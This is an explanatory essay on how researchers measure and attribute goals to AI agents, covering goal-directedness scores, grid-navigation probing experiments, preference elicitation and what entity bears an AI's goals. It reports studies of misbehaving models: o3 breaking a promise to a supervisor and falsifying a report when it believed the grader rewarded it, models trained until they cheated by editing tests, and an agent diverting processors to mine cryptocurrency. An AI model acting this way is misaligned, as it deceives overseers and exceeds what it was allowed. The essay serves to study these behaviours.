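Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the usefulness of attributing a goal can't be measured, but some of their objections have technical answers. They imagine a mouse in a grid with no cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. In a second case, a stone replaces the mouse. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. In all three cases every available policy earns the same, so MEG is zero, which seems the right answer for the stone and the black hole. Everitt and colleagues' score is undefined, because the best result the agent's abilities allow equals the random result and the formula then divides by zero, but an investigator can easily add a rule for that.

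The empty grid is a bigger problem for MEG, because a mouse that searches every corner scores the same as one that falls asleep. MEG therefore has the same difficulty with missing goals as an account based on paths alone.

Another objection is that usefulness is hard to compute when agents respond to each other. Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in the grid, each of which decides where to go by watching the other. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The causal diagram now contains a loop, and the standard method of calculating probabilities from such diagrams doesn't work on loops. Game theory offers ways around this, but they require assumptions about what the mice know and whether they are rivals, and the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

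This is a serious practical difficulty, especially now that AI agents often work in teams, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to measure. An investigator can hold one mouse's policy fixed, treat that mouse as part of the surroundings, and score the other. The result applies only to a mouse with that companion, but every score depends on the surroundings in which it was measured.

Rajcic and Søgaard make a stronger point when they ask how finely to describe a goal. Any description can be given one more condition, and they see no general way to decide whether the longer or shorter version is correct. The choice can make the difference between a positive score and zero. Suppose one square has cheddar, the other has brie, and the mouse goes to the cheddar nine times in ten. The mouse scores 0.37 nats for the goal of getting cheddar but zero for the goal of getting cheese, because both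 squares have cheese.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that any agent that never acts at random gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so they think scoring a language model on the text it produces would be uninformative. They avoid this trivial result by leaving the agent's own actions out of the list of variables. But someone still has to choose which variables to include, and if they omit what the agent is really after, the score may be misleadingly low.

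No improvement in technique will remove this dependence, but it's less damaging than Rajcic and Søgaard suggest. A passenger on a train is moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and not at all relative to her seat, and both figures are objective. The mouse's scores of 0.37 for cheddar and zero for cheese are objective in the same way. But there is no single figure for how goal-directed the mouse is, independent of any description. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score reveals a relation between a system and the framework used to model it. That seems correct, and an interpretationist could accept it and still hold that the relation is real.

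Looking inside the system may not supply the missing description. Rajcic and Søgaard observe that two systems can pursue the same goal with quite different internals, and that a mouse that learns to look for something yellow may be after cheese without representing cheese. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained a classifier to identify each network's task from its weights. The classifier did no better than chance, which they take as a sign that networks don't encode goals directly. This is weak evidence, as they partly admit, because the fault may lie with the classifier. Goals may also be hard to find in raw weights because networks that behave identically can have very different weights.

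### What behaviour leaves open

Even if everyone agrees on how to describe an agent's goal, its past behaviour may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for an idealised agent. The agent always takes the action that its model of the world implies is best, and it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in its training environment. The proof assumes that the observer knows the agent's goal and has unlimited data from that environment.

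In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and the effect of each may depend on the patient's blood pressure. Doctors then start giving every patient a second drug that sets blood pressure to a level that only 40% of patients had before. Two different world models fit all the earlier data exactly:

| World model | Treatment 1 succeeds | Treatment 0 succeeds | What the AI will choose |
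|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | Treatment 1 |
| B | 40% | 80% | Treatment 0 |

They disagree because 60% of patients never had that blood pressure in training, so the data don't show how those patients would respond. The observer can infer only that the AI rates treatment 1 somewhere between 40 percentage points worse and 80 points better than treatment 0.

The observer can better predict the AI's choice when the new situation resembles the old one. Suppose that 90% of patients already had that blood pressure, and that among them treatment 1 succeeded in 90% of cases and treatment 0 in 20%. Overall, treatment 1 would succeed in at least 81% of cases, even if it failed all the remaining patients, and treatment 0 would succeed in at most 28%, even if it cured them all. The observer can then be sure the AI will choose treatment 1.

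But Bellot and colleagues show that if the agent learns only that something about a variable has changed, and not how, no past behaviour can rule out any decision. The same is true if the observer doesn't know the agent's utility function and can't assume anything about how it relates to the reward she sees. Even in the training environment, behaviour alone can't establish some of the agent's beliefs, such as whether it believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group.

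These limits hold in principle for a particular body of evidence, but Bellot and colleagues also show that observing the agent in more environments narrows the range of possible world models. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have a world model encoded in its policy, at least in environments that it can observe fully. An observer who runs enough varied tests should therefore be able to learn a good deal about that model from the agent's behaviour. The proof doesn't show whether the agent uses the model to plan.

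### Using a relative score

An investigator studying a coding agent can compare its scores for passing the tests and for producing a working program without a universal scale. She should use tasks where the two goals call for different actions, and give a minus sign to scores for results worse than chance. If she repeats the same tasks after every round of training, a steady rise in the score for passing tests would be a useful warning, whatever the absolute figures mean. She should make the set of tasks as varied as possible, because two almost identical agents can get very different scores if one different move at the start takes them into different surroundings, as MacDermott and colleagues note.

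A low score is much less useful than a high one, because it could mean that the agent has no such goal, that it lacks the ability to pursue it, or that the investigator didn't test the right variable. MEG can therefore show that an agent gives little sign of the goals she tested, but not that it has no dangerous goals. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures may have practical value, but they would rather place agents in realistic simulations with other agents and watch for persistence and respect for norms, without specifying a goal beforehand. This might reveal goals that nobody had listed, if the simulation is realistic enough to bring them out.

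MacDermott and colleagues also hope to apply MEG to utility functions defined over a network's internal states, so that investigators would no longer have to think up every candidate goal themselves. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests an agent's behaviour in controlled environments and uses probes to check whether its actions make sense given what it represents about its surroundings and its plans. It uses probes as well as behavioural tests because an agent that keeps failing may lack the ability to succeed rather than the goal.

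## What do experiments find when a model's behaviour and its internal states are compared?

An agent that takes a wrong turn may not be trying to reach the goal, or it may be mistaken about where the goal is. Everitt and colleagues addressed a similar problem by testing a model's abilities separately. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal and colleagues instead searched a model's activations for a map of its surroundings and checked whether the model's moves made sense given that map. Other researchers have changed what a model believes to find out what it wants, or have asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes.

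### Finding the way through a grid

Arghal and colleagues used GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model that anyone can download and examine. They gave the model a grid drawn in text, with symbols for walls, open floor, the goal and its own position, and told it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model chose one move at a time. The grids came in five sizes, from 7 by 7 squares to 15 by 15, and six wall densities, from open floor to a maze with no loops. There were ten grids of each kind, and the model attempted each grid ten times.

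Accuracy, the share of moves on a shortest path to the goal, fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open floor to 66.6% in the mazes. The prompt contained only the current grid, so pushing the agent off course would have been the same as giving it a new starting point. Persistence and plasticity are therefore nearly equivalent in this task. By either standard, the agent was strongly directed at the goal on easy grids and less so on hard ones.

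The researchers also reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal, none of which changes a grid's difficulty. Across 300 pairs of grids, they found no significant difference in success or accuracy. However, this test could miss a directional bias. If the original grids already had goals in every direction, an agent that was better at going left than right would do better on some mirrored grids and worse on others, and the differences would mostly cancel out.

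A key with no door to open had more effect. In grids where a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key first, it reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. Away from the edges of an open grid, at most half of random moves bring an agent closer to a given square, so 75% is probably well above chance. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

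Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. The prompt may have contributed, since it explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the agent needs the key to open a door. An observer can't tell from the path alone whether the agent likes keys or mistakenly believes there is a door ahead.

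### Wrong for the grid but right by the map

The researchers trained probes on the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason, to find out how it represented the grid. Given these activations and a square's coordinates, each probe had to classify the square as the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. A small neural network classified about 70% of squares correctly. A linear probe classified only 39% correctly, so the model doesn't seem to store the map in an easily readable form. The neural network usually placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions, but it was poor at finding walls.

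Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on the decoded map and compared them with what the agent did.

| Density of walls | Moves right for the real grid | Moves right for the decoded map | Share of wrong moves that were right for the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open floor) | 100% | 94.6% | no wrong moves |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
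| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 (maze) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged over the five grid sizes, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong for the real grid were right for the decoded one. Suppose the goal is to the east, but the model's map places it to the west, and the agent goes west. On a trajectory-based account, this is just a move away from the goal, and it lowers the agent's score. An observer who can attribute beliefs to the agent could also say that it was trying to reach the goal but had the wrong map.

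A defender of the trajectory-based account could include the activations among the system's states, as Flint included a computer's memory. But to say that the move was right according to the agent's own map, the observer has to treat the activations as representing a layout that may differ from the real grid. She is then attributing a belief to the agent, because she is treating the activations as something that can be true or false and that guides its actions.

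Arghal and colleagues don't report how well an unrelated map would have done, so it is hard to judge how strongly the 57.9% supports that description. In a corridor with two open directions, about half of the agent's wrong moves would be right on a map that put the goal at a random end. The decoded map also fits the agent's behaviour slightly worse overall than the real grid does. Out of every 100 moves, about 87 were right on the real grid. Seven or eight of the other 13 were right on the decoded map, but at least a dozen of the 87 were wrong on it.

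The decoded map is probably only a rough copy of what the model uses, because the probe reads activations from before the model reasons, and the model can still use the text of the grid while reasoning. The researchers tried to allow for this by counting a move as right if it suited any of several likely positions of the agent and the goal. The decoded maps then fitted the moves better than the real grid did, but accepting more positions also makes more moves count as right. Some of the agent's errors probably come from an inaccurate internal map of the grid, although the share is uncertain.

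### Reasoning and intervention

After the model reasoned about its move, the accuracy of the decoded map dropped from 75% to 60%. A second probe, which predicted the agent's coming moves, improved on the next move from 41.5% to 66.5% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. For plans of five moves or more, the probe did better with activations from before reasoning, although it got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues think that reasoning shifts the model from representing the layout to choosing its next action. But the probes read only a few tokens, so the map may still be present elsewhere in the model.

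A representationalist needs evidence that the map drives the agent's moves as well as carrying information. To test this, the researchers took pairs of small grids that called for different moves because the agent or the goal was in a different place, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying them at a single layer never changed the agent's move in 456 attempts. Copying them at every layer at once could change it, but replacing all the activations for the grid is much like showing the model the other grid.

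The agent may still use the map despite these failures, because the unedited layers still carried information about the original grid. But nobody has yet done the equivalent of the Othello experiment, which would be to change only the decoded position of the goal and see whether the agent walks to the wrong square.

An agent's beliefs would matter most when it can't see the whole grid at once. Arghal and colleagues hid the unexplored squares, but GPT-OSS-20B ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model, also went back to known dead ends. The researchers couldn't tell whether these failures came from poor ability or weak pursuit of the goal, so they left this setting for later work.

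### Changing a belief to reveal a desire

Changing a belief can distinguish desires that lead to the same behaviour, as with the coding agent deciding whether to run its tests again. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, simulated pedestrians who prefer some places to others and may wrongly believe that a place is closed. A pedestrian might take the same path to a café because it is her favourite or because she thinks her favourite is closed. If someone tells her that every café is open, she will change course only in the second case.

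*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) applied this reasoning to language models. A grader is an automated process that scores a model's answers, for example during training. If the grader rewards exactly what users want, a model that aims to please users will behave just like one that aims for a high score. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

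Many of their tests used harmless questions of programming style. In the language Python, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression. Three idealised models show why the beliefs have to change:

| What the model believes | Aims to please users | Aims for a high score | Has a habit of writing loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users want loops and the grader rewards loops | loop | loop | loop |
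| Users want loops and the grader rewards one-liners | loop | one-liner | loop |
| Users want one-liners and the grader rewards loops | one-liner | loop | loop |

With the beliefs in the first row, all three models write the same code. Setting users against the grader picks out the model that aims for a high score, and reversing the conflict separates the model that pleases users from the one with a fixed habit. Højmark and colleagues train one copy of a model on each conflict and measure:

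gap = (rate of one-liners when only the grader favours them) − (rate of one-liners when only users favour them)

The gap is 1 for the model that aims for a high score, −1 for the model that pleases users and 0 for the model with the habit. For most comparisons, the researchers first convert the rates to log-odds so that a difference still shows when a style is already very common or very rare.

The early attempts changed only one belief, and failed. In one case, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured one-liners. It inferred that the leadership must want to follow EU law, and wrote one-liners. Teaching the model that two parties want opposite things rules out this inference.

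Højmark and colleagues instilled the beliefs by training each copy on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. They chose this over stating the grader's preference in the prompt, which a model might disbelieve or recognise as a test. When they did put such preferences in a prompt, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and sided with the user.

They checked the method on three versions of the model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The gap nearly always favoured the party that the version was trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, where the gap slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to that version's weak training, which is plausible because the gap already favoured the grader in the original model. Still, a small gap in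 the grader's favour is poor evidence of what a model mainly wants. A change in the gap between two versions of a model is better evidence, because both were given the same documents.

### Whose side the model took

The main subject was OpenAI's o3, at four stages of a single run of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, the leadership and EU law. Their behaviour changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The shift towards the grader was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on some more realistic ones.

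In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, while the other had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
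|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promise nearly every time when it predicted that honesty would score well. Someone who tested only that version would have called it honest. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding problems until they cheated by editing the tests. These models resemble the coding agent that cares about passing tests rather than writing a working program. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points, although the documents never mentioned editing tests. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

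The documents were false, so following them didn't raise any model's score. The models' paths therefore converged on what would have brought high scores if the models' beliefs had been correct, rather than on high scores themselves. This fits Stalnaker's definition of a desire almost exactly. A trajectory-based account could define the target as "whatever the model believes the grader rewards", but that definition would mention a belief.

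The argument assumes that the documents changed the model's beliefs but not its desires. This is reasonable because the documents described what each party wanted and never showed a model obeying anyone. But Højmark and colleagues didn't broadly check for other changes, and they warn that more capable models may notice the implanted beliefs. Their method also doesn't distinguish a model that wants a high score for its own sake from one that wants it as protection against retraining. Changing a different belief might distinguish them. If a model came to believe that its scores no longer affected whether anyone retrained it, it would have reason to keep pursuing high scores only if it valued them for their own sake.

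### Choosing between outcomes

Researchers can also ask a model directly what it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 language models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They put the options in both orders and fitted a utility function to the choices. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is:

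P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns any number into a probability. If the average utility of x is 1 higher than that of y and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models' preferences contain cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random preferences would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. Probes could also predict a model's utilities from its activations, more accurately in larger models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers concluded that language models have real value systems, some of them disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied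 that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

They found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini hardly changed when they reworded the question, translated it, added typing errors or placed it after a long software log. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested five other models and changed the task around the question. A model might have to make the same choice while writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. When one model's preferences between countries were tested, paraphrasing the question made a significant difference in 10% of comparisons, and changing the task made one in 37%.

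Trhlik and colleagues then used 50 outcomes like those in *Utility Engineering*. The overall order was stable across tasks (average correlation 0.96), but on average 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was about 2.5 times the lowest. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions, but it did so for none when it only had to answer the question.

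These shifts could come from changes in the model's beliefs rather than its desires. A model that always wants to write what its reader expects would choose differently in a school essay and a Reddit post because it has different beliefs about the reader. Trhlik and colleagues leave this possibility open. Either way, an exchange rate from one setting is a poor guide to what the model will do in another.

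### Order, and whether it matters to the model

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that anyone can fit a utility function to a fixed set of choices, so the better test is whether the preferences extend to new cases. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 of the original outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other statements. As an outcome becomes more desirable, a consistent model should choose it at least as often. On average, models met this condition across all seven versions in only 59.5% of cases, and larger models weren't reliably better.

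This standard is strict, because a drop from 10 choices out of 20 to 9 counts as a failure. The models' choices mostly moved in the right direction, and when offered two versions of the same outcome, the models chose the better one 97% of the time. The results fit a model with a rough sense of what is better, but they don't support a precise utility for every outcome.

A single model may also have several rankings. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) found patterns of choice that no single ranking with random noise could produce, even when the wording and order of the options were held fixed. When asked whom a runaway car should sacrifice, GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than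 the athlete. A mixture of several rankings often predicted such choices better than a single ranking did. The same kind of inconsistency appeared when models compared the populations of cities, so it isn't limited to values.

Even a consistent ranking of outcomes may have little effect on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted a ranking for each of seven models, and these rankings predicted 94.4% of new choices. They then asked the models to write essays, translations and other texts for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the text won. Judges who didn't know about the promise preferred the text written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Urging the model to do its best raised the figure to 76.8%.

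The models could therefore have done better work, but the promise didn't lead them to do it. The rankings may not be desires, or the models may not have believed the sponsor, since even a strong desire gives no reason to work harder for a reward one doesn't expect. But the models wrote worse texts when the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, so they didn't ignore such promises altogether. *Utility Engineering* had asked models to state their preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) argues for studying choices between real tasks instead, and cites work that found only moderate consistency in such choices.

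### What each design can decide between

Someone who holds a trajectory-based account can accept the grid scores without deciding whether the decoded map is a belief. But the prompt stated the goal, so the scores can't show what the model would pursue without an instruction. On an attributed-desire account, the map can show that when the model seemed uninterested in the goal, it was really making a mistake. An interpretationist might be satisfied if the map predicted moves that couldn't be predicted from the real grid. A representationalist would also need to see the model's moves change when someone altered the map.

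Swapping beliefs provides the strongest evidence here for attributing desires, because the resulting pattern of behaviour is hard to describe without them. But this method measures only behaviour, so it can't settle the dispute between interpretationists and representationalists. Højmark and colleagues cite a more directly relevant finding from Anthropic, that pushing the activations of Claude Fable 5 against its representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The representation evidently helps cause the model's behaviour, but it could be a belief about how the grader works rather than a desire for a high score.

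A forced choice involves no path to an outcome, so it can't test a trajectory-based account. But it can suggest goals that investigators hadn't thought of. An investigator could take an outcome that a model ranks highly, make it reachable in the middle of an unrelated task, and see whether the model takes extra steps to bring it about. If it did, she could block that route and see whether the model tries another, then convince the model that the outcome had already happened and see whether it stops.

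## Are an AI system's goals its own, and what is it that has them?

A homing torpedo and a salmon both steer toward a target and correct their course when something pushes them aside. Most people would say that the salmon has a goal of its own, while the torpedo is only carrying out its crew's wishes. Neither family of accounts explains this difference, because neither depends on who or what gave the system its goal. Both also assume that the investigator knows which thing she is studying. That is easy to know with a salmon but harder with a chatbot, which can hold thousands of conversations at once, on machines in several cities, and play a different character in each.

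### Purposes from outside

In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, a summary of his article in *Mind & Language*, Shea (2026) argues that AI agents and organisms have fundamentally different kinds of purposes. He accepts that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes, but he argues that at present they act for purposes that others have imposed on them, whereas organisms have purposes of their own. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, traces the influence of this old contrast between organisms and artefacts through the twentieth century.

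Shea's criterion concerns how a purpose arises. He writes that purposes in nature arise "in synergy with goal-directed behaviour", in a way that is absent from current AI systems. A bacterium shows one way this could work. Swimming takes it to food, which keeps it alive and lets it divide into descendants that swim the same way, so the result of the behaviour helps to keep the behaviour going. Hossaini's *Modelling the Threat from AI* draws a similar contrast between living things, which use energy from their surroundings to maintain and reproduce themselves, and AI systems, which pursue only goals that others assign. When a coding agent gets the tests to pass, the benefit goes to its user, and the agent keeps running only if someone decides to keep paying for it.

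Shea denies that an AI system acquires a purpose of its own as soon as it pursues a goal nobody intended. The torpedo that turned towards a pod of whales suggests why. It had departed from its crew's purpose, but few people would say that hunting whales had become its own purpose.

If the bacterium is a good guide to what Shea means, an AI system would need a goal that helped to sustain the system when achieved in order to have its own purposes. The Alibaba agent that diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency would come closer if its earnings paid for the processors it ran on, and if copies that earned more ran for longer. Shea doesn't think only living things could ever have their own purposes. He already sees "tiny hints" of this in AI, but points out that developers could choose to build increasingly powerful tools instead.

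One difficulty is that training resembles natural selection, since what a model achieved in training helps explain what it does now. A defender of Shea could reply that people chose the rewards. But people also chose which sheepdogs to breed from, and a collie that has no sheep and rounds up children instead seems to do it for its own satisfaction. The defender could add that the collie, unlike the model, also feeds and protects itself. That difference doesn't settle whether the herding is the collie's purpose or the breeder's.

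### Goals that guide the agent

Richard Ngo uses the phrase "a goal of its own" differently, to separate what a system itself wants to achieve from what it was designed or selected to do well. Insects, for example, help to run complex societies without understanding them, because evolution gave them the right instincts. Ngo thinks a system pursues goals of its own to the extent that it understands that its behaviour affects the world, considers many possible plans and chooses between them by their outcomes. The extent also depends on how far ahead it looks, how unified it is and how readily it changes its plans. These criteria don't depend on where the goal came from. Evolution shaped human motives in small groups, but a person who devotes her life to science or politics has made those goals her own.

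In their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton also describe agency as a set of capacities that come in degrees. An agent represents its surroundings, has goals, forms expectations, makes plans and decisions, monitors itself, learns from its mistakes, and does all this more or less independently. A sponge larva that swims towards the light has a little agency, and so does a robotic vacuum cleaner, but a grain of sand in a current has none.

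Chai and Railton agree with Shea that current AI systems mostly get their goals from people and work out the sub-goals and plans themselves. But they don't think agency has to work this way. People and other animals revise their final goals as well as their plans, which makes them more adaptable than a creature with fixed responses. An AI system that revised its final goals would presumably have formed its own goal by their standards, though by Shea's it might still have only rearranged the purposes people gave it.

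The psychologist Michael Tomasello likewise focuses on how an agent is organised. *Agency and Intentionality* (Tomasello, 2025) starts from the fact that evolution can't prepare an organism for every situation. Some organisms have instead evolved as feedback control systems that pursue goals, decide how best to pursue them in the current situation, and monitor whether their actions are working. Tomasello distinguishes several types of agent by how they regulate themselves. *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025) recommends that AI researchers study the increasingly complex designs that evolved on the way to humans.

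A coding agent that runs the tests after each change and revises its plan has at least a rough version of this organisation, although it isn't a product of nature. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* objects that psychological agency always presupposes a living organism, which Tomasello leaves out. This is true of every animal, but it doesn't show that nothing else could be organised in the same way.

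### Does it matter where a goal came from?

If two networks have identical weights, they will choose each action with the same probability when given the same prompts and tools, even if developers deliberately trained one to get tests to pass and the other acquired that tendency by accident. Once a system's state and surroundings are fixed, the origin of its goal makes no further difference to how it pursues that goal.

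Investigators never know the whole state, so a goal's origin is useful evidence about what the system will do. A goal that comes from a prompt will probably disappear when someone deletes the prompt. A goal that sustains the system, like the bacterium's, is likely to appear in many situations. But a goal from outside can still be strong. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* holds that designers impose the ends of AI systems, yet it treats power-seeking and self-preservation as structural features that people will have to manage. Ownership therefore seems to matter more for deciding who is responsible, and whether an AI system has interests, than for predicting what it will do.

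### Unity of purpose

In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2025), Shea defends his requirement that an agent's goals be coherent with the example of a buffet, where he wants to eat but also wants his friends to think well of him. If he gives the two goals fairly stable weights, he will eat a moderate amount, but if the weights keep changing, one action may undo what another achieved, no matter how cleverly he plans each one.

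Shea treats coherence as a matter of degree, since people are often incoherent. He thinks the need for coherence grows as a system's ways of choosing actions become more complex, and that engineers will have to create that coherence through design or training.

Whether an AI system is coherent depends on where its boundaries are. The same network may write a landlord's demand for rent in one conversation and the tenant's refusal in another. If the network is a single agent, it is working against itself, but if each conversation contains a separate agent, both agents may be coherent. Shea's requirement therefore can't be applied to a language model until someone has decided what the agent is.

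### Candidates for the bearer

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers tries to identify the thing that answers when someone types a question. He speaks of quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires so that he doesn't first have to decide whether language models have minds. A system has a quasi-desire if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing the corresponding desire. Interpretationists use this test for real desires, but Chalmers's definition doesn't claim that passing it is enough for one.

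The main candidates for the bearer of a goal are these:

| Candidate | What it is | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network | It behaves very differently in different conversations |
| Hardware | The particular machines that run the network | A conversation can move between machines, and one machine can serve many conversations |
| Virtual instance | One model's processing of one conversation, on whatever machines | It ends if the company switches to another model partway through |
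| Thread | A chain of instances, each taking over the conversation so far | It can pass through very different networks |
| Persona | A stable character that the network presents | It can change within a conversation and reappear in others |
| Agent with tools and memory | The network together with its scaffolding and files | Someone can replace its parts one at a time |

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe five things that Chalmers looks for in a candidate for what has an AI system's beliefs and desires. It should actually process the inputs and produce the outputs, last through the conversation, have coherent apparent beliefs and desires, have the beliefs and desires that people attribute to it, and be a single unified system. Chalmers rejects the model partly because it is an abstract object that doesn't change during a conversation. He rejects the hardware because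 one reply may come from New York and the next from Texas. He settles on the thread, which can continue even when the model changes.

Beckmann and Butlin prefer the virtual instance to the thread. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them to choose later tokens. For example, when Claude was writing a couplet and had to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before it began the second line, which ended in that word. Suppose a different model had taken over after the words "His hunger". The new model would receive the text but not the stored results, and might finish with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains two minds, one after the other. If the same model continues on another machine, it recomputes almost the same results, so it still has the plan to write "rabbit".

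The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that even one model's successive steps don't make a lasting individual, because they share little more than a transcript. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the results stored from earlier steps carry much more than the transcript does. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the prediction at the 101st token can draw on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate channels from earlier tokens.

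Whether a goal belongs to a thread or a virtual instance may depend on the goal. "Get the tests to pass" is written in the conversation, so a new model can read it and keep pursuing it. A plan that exists only in the old model's activations will probably be lost.

Some goals outlast any single conversation because they are stored outside it. The Smallville agent's wish to hold a party was in its memory file. In the grid experiments by Arghal and colleagues, the prompt contained only the current grid, so each move passed on only the agent's new position to the next. By Chalmers's definition, each move would seem to belong to a new thread. The system that travelled all the way to the goal was the network together with the software that kept prompting it. An investigator could test how far a goal depends on each part by replacing the network but keeping the files, then wiping the files but keeping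 the network.

An AI agent may have no single self, but Chai and Railton point out that companies don't either. A company can outlive all its members, own property that none of them owns and pursue goals that aren't simply theirs.

### The character and the network

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that an AI system's goals usually belong to a character. All three work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. On their account, a network learns in pre-training to simulate all kinds of people and fictional characters, because that helps it predict text. Post-training then refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. The network is like an author, and the Assistant is like a character in the author's story. It makes sense to say that Hamlet wants revenge, and that the wish is his rather than Shakespeare's, although Shakespeare gave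 it to him. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to talk about the Assistant's goals in the same way, even if the network has none.

This helps explain why narrow training can have broad effects. When developers train a model to write insecure code without being asked, it may also start saying it wants to harm people. The training examples are evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is, and someone who secretly sabotages code is more likely than most to be malicious. If the user in those examples asks for insecure code, the wider change doesn't occur, because writing it no longer suggests malice.

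Beckmann and Butlin describe such characters as possible basins of attraction. Networks trained on bad medical advice changed in very similar ways to networks trained on reckless advice about extreme sports, and a conversation that has reached the malicious character is hard to steer back. These findings resemble plasticity and persistence, but the paths lead to a character, and the findings don't show what that character is trying to achieve.

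Beckmann and Butlin also tested what sustains a character. They gave the model Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had come to present itself as conscious. They then left the text unchanged but altered the results the model had stored from processing its own earlier words, shifting them towards the usual Assistant character. When asked ten times who it was, the unaltered version always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the altered version always called itself a language model. The experiment was small, but it suggests that the character depends on more than the text of the conversation.

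It doesn't settle whether the conversation contained one individual whose personality had changed or two. Beckmann and Butlin compare the case to that of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his brain. People generally regard him as the same man, and he kept his memories. A new character in a conversation also has access to what the old one left behind. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues instead that a character's mind emerges between a user and one or more models as each tries to predict the other, so it doesn't belong to any particular network.

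Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant character accounts for everything an AI system does. On one extreme view, the network is a neutral simulator, like an operating system, and only the characters it simulates have goals. On the opposite view, the network is an alien creature, which AI researchers call a shoggoth, that plays the Assistant for its own reasons.

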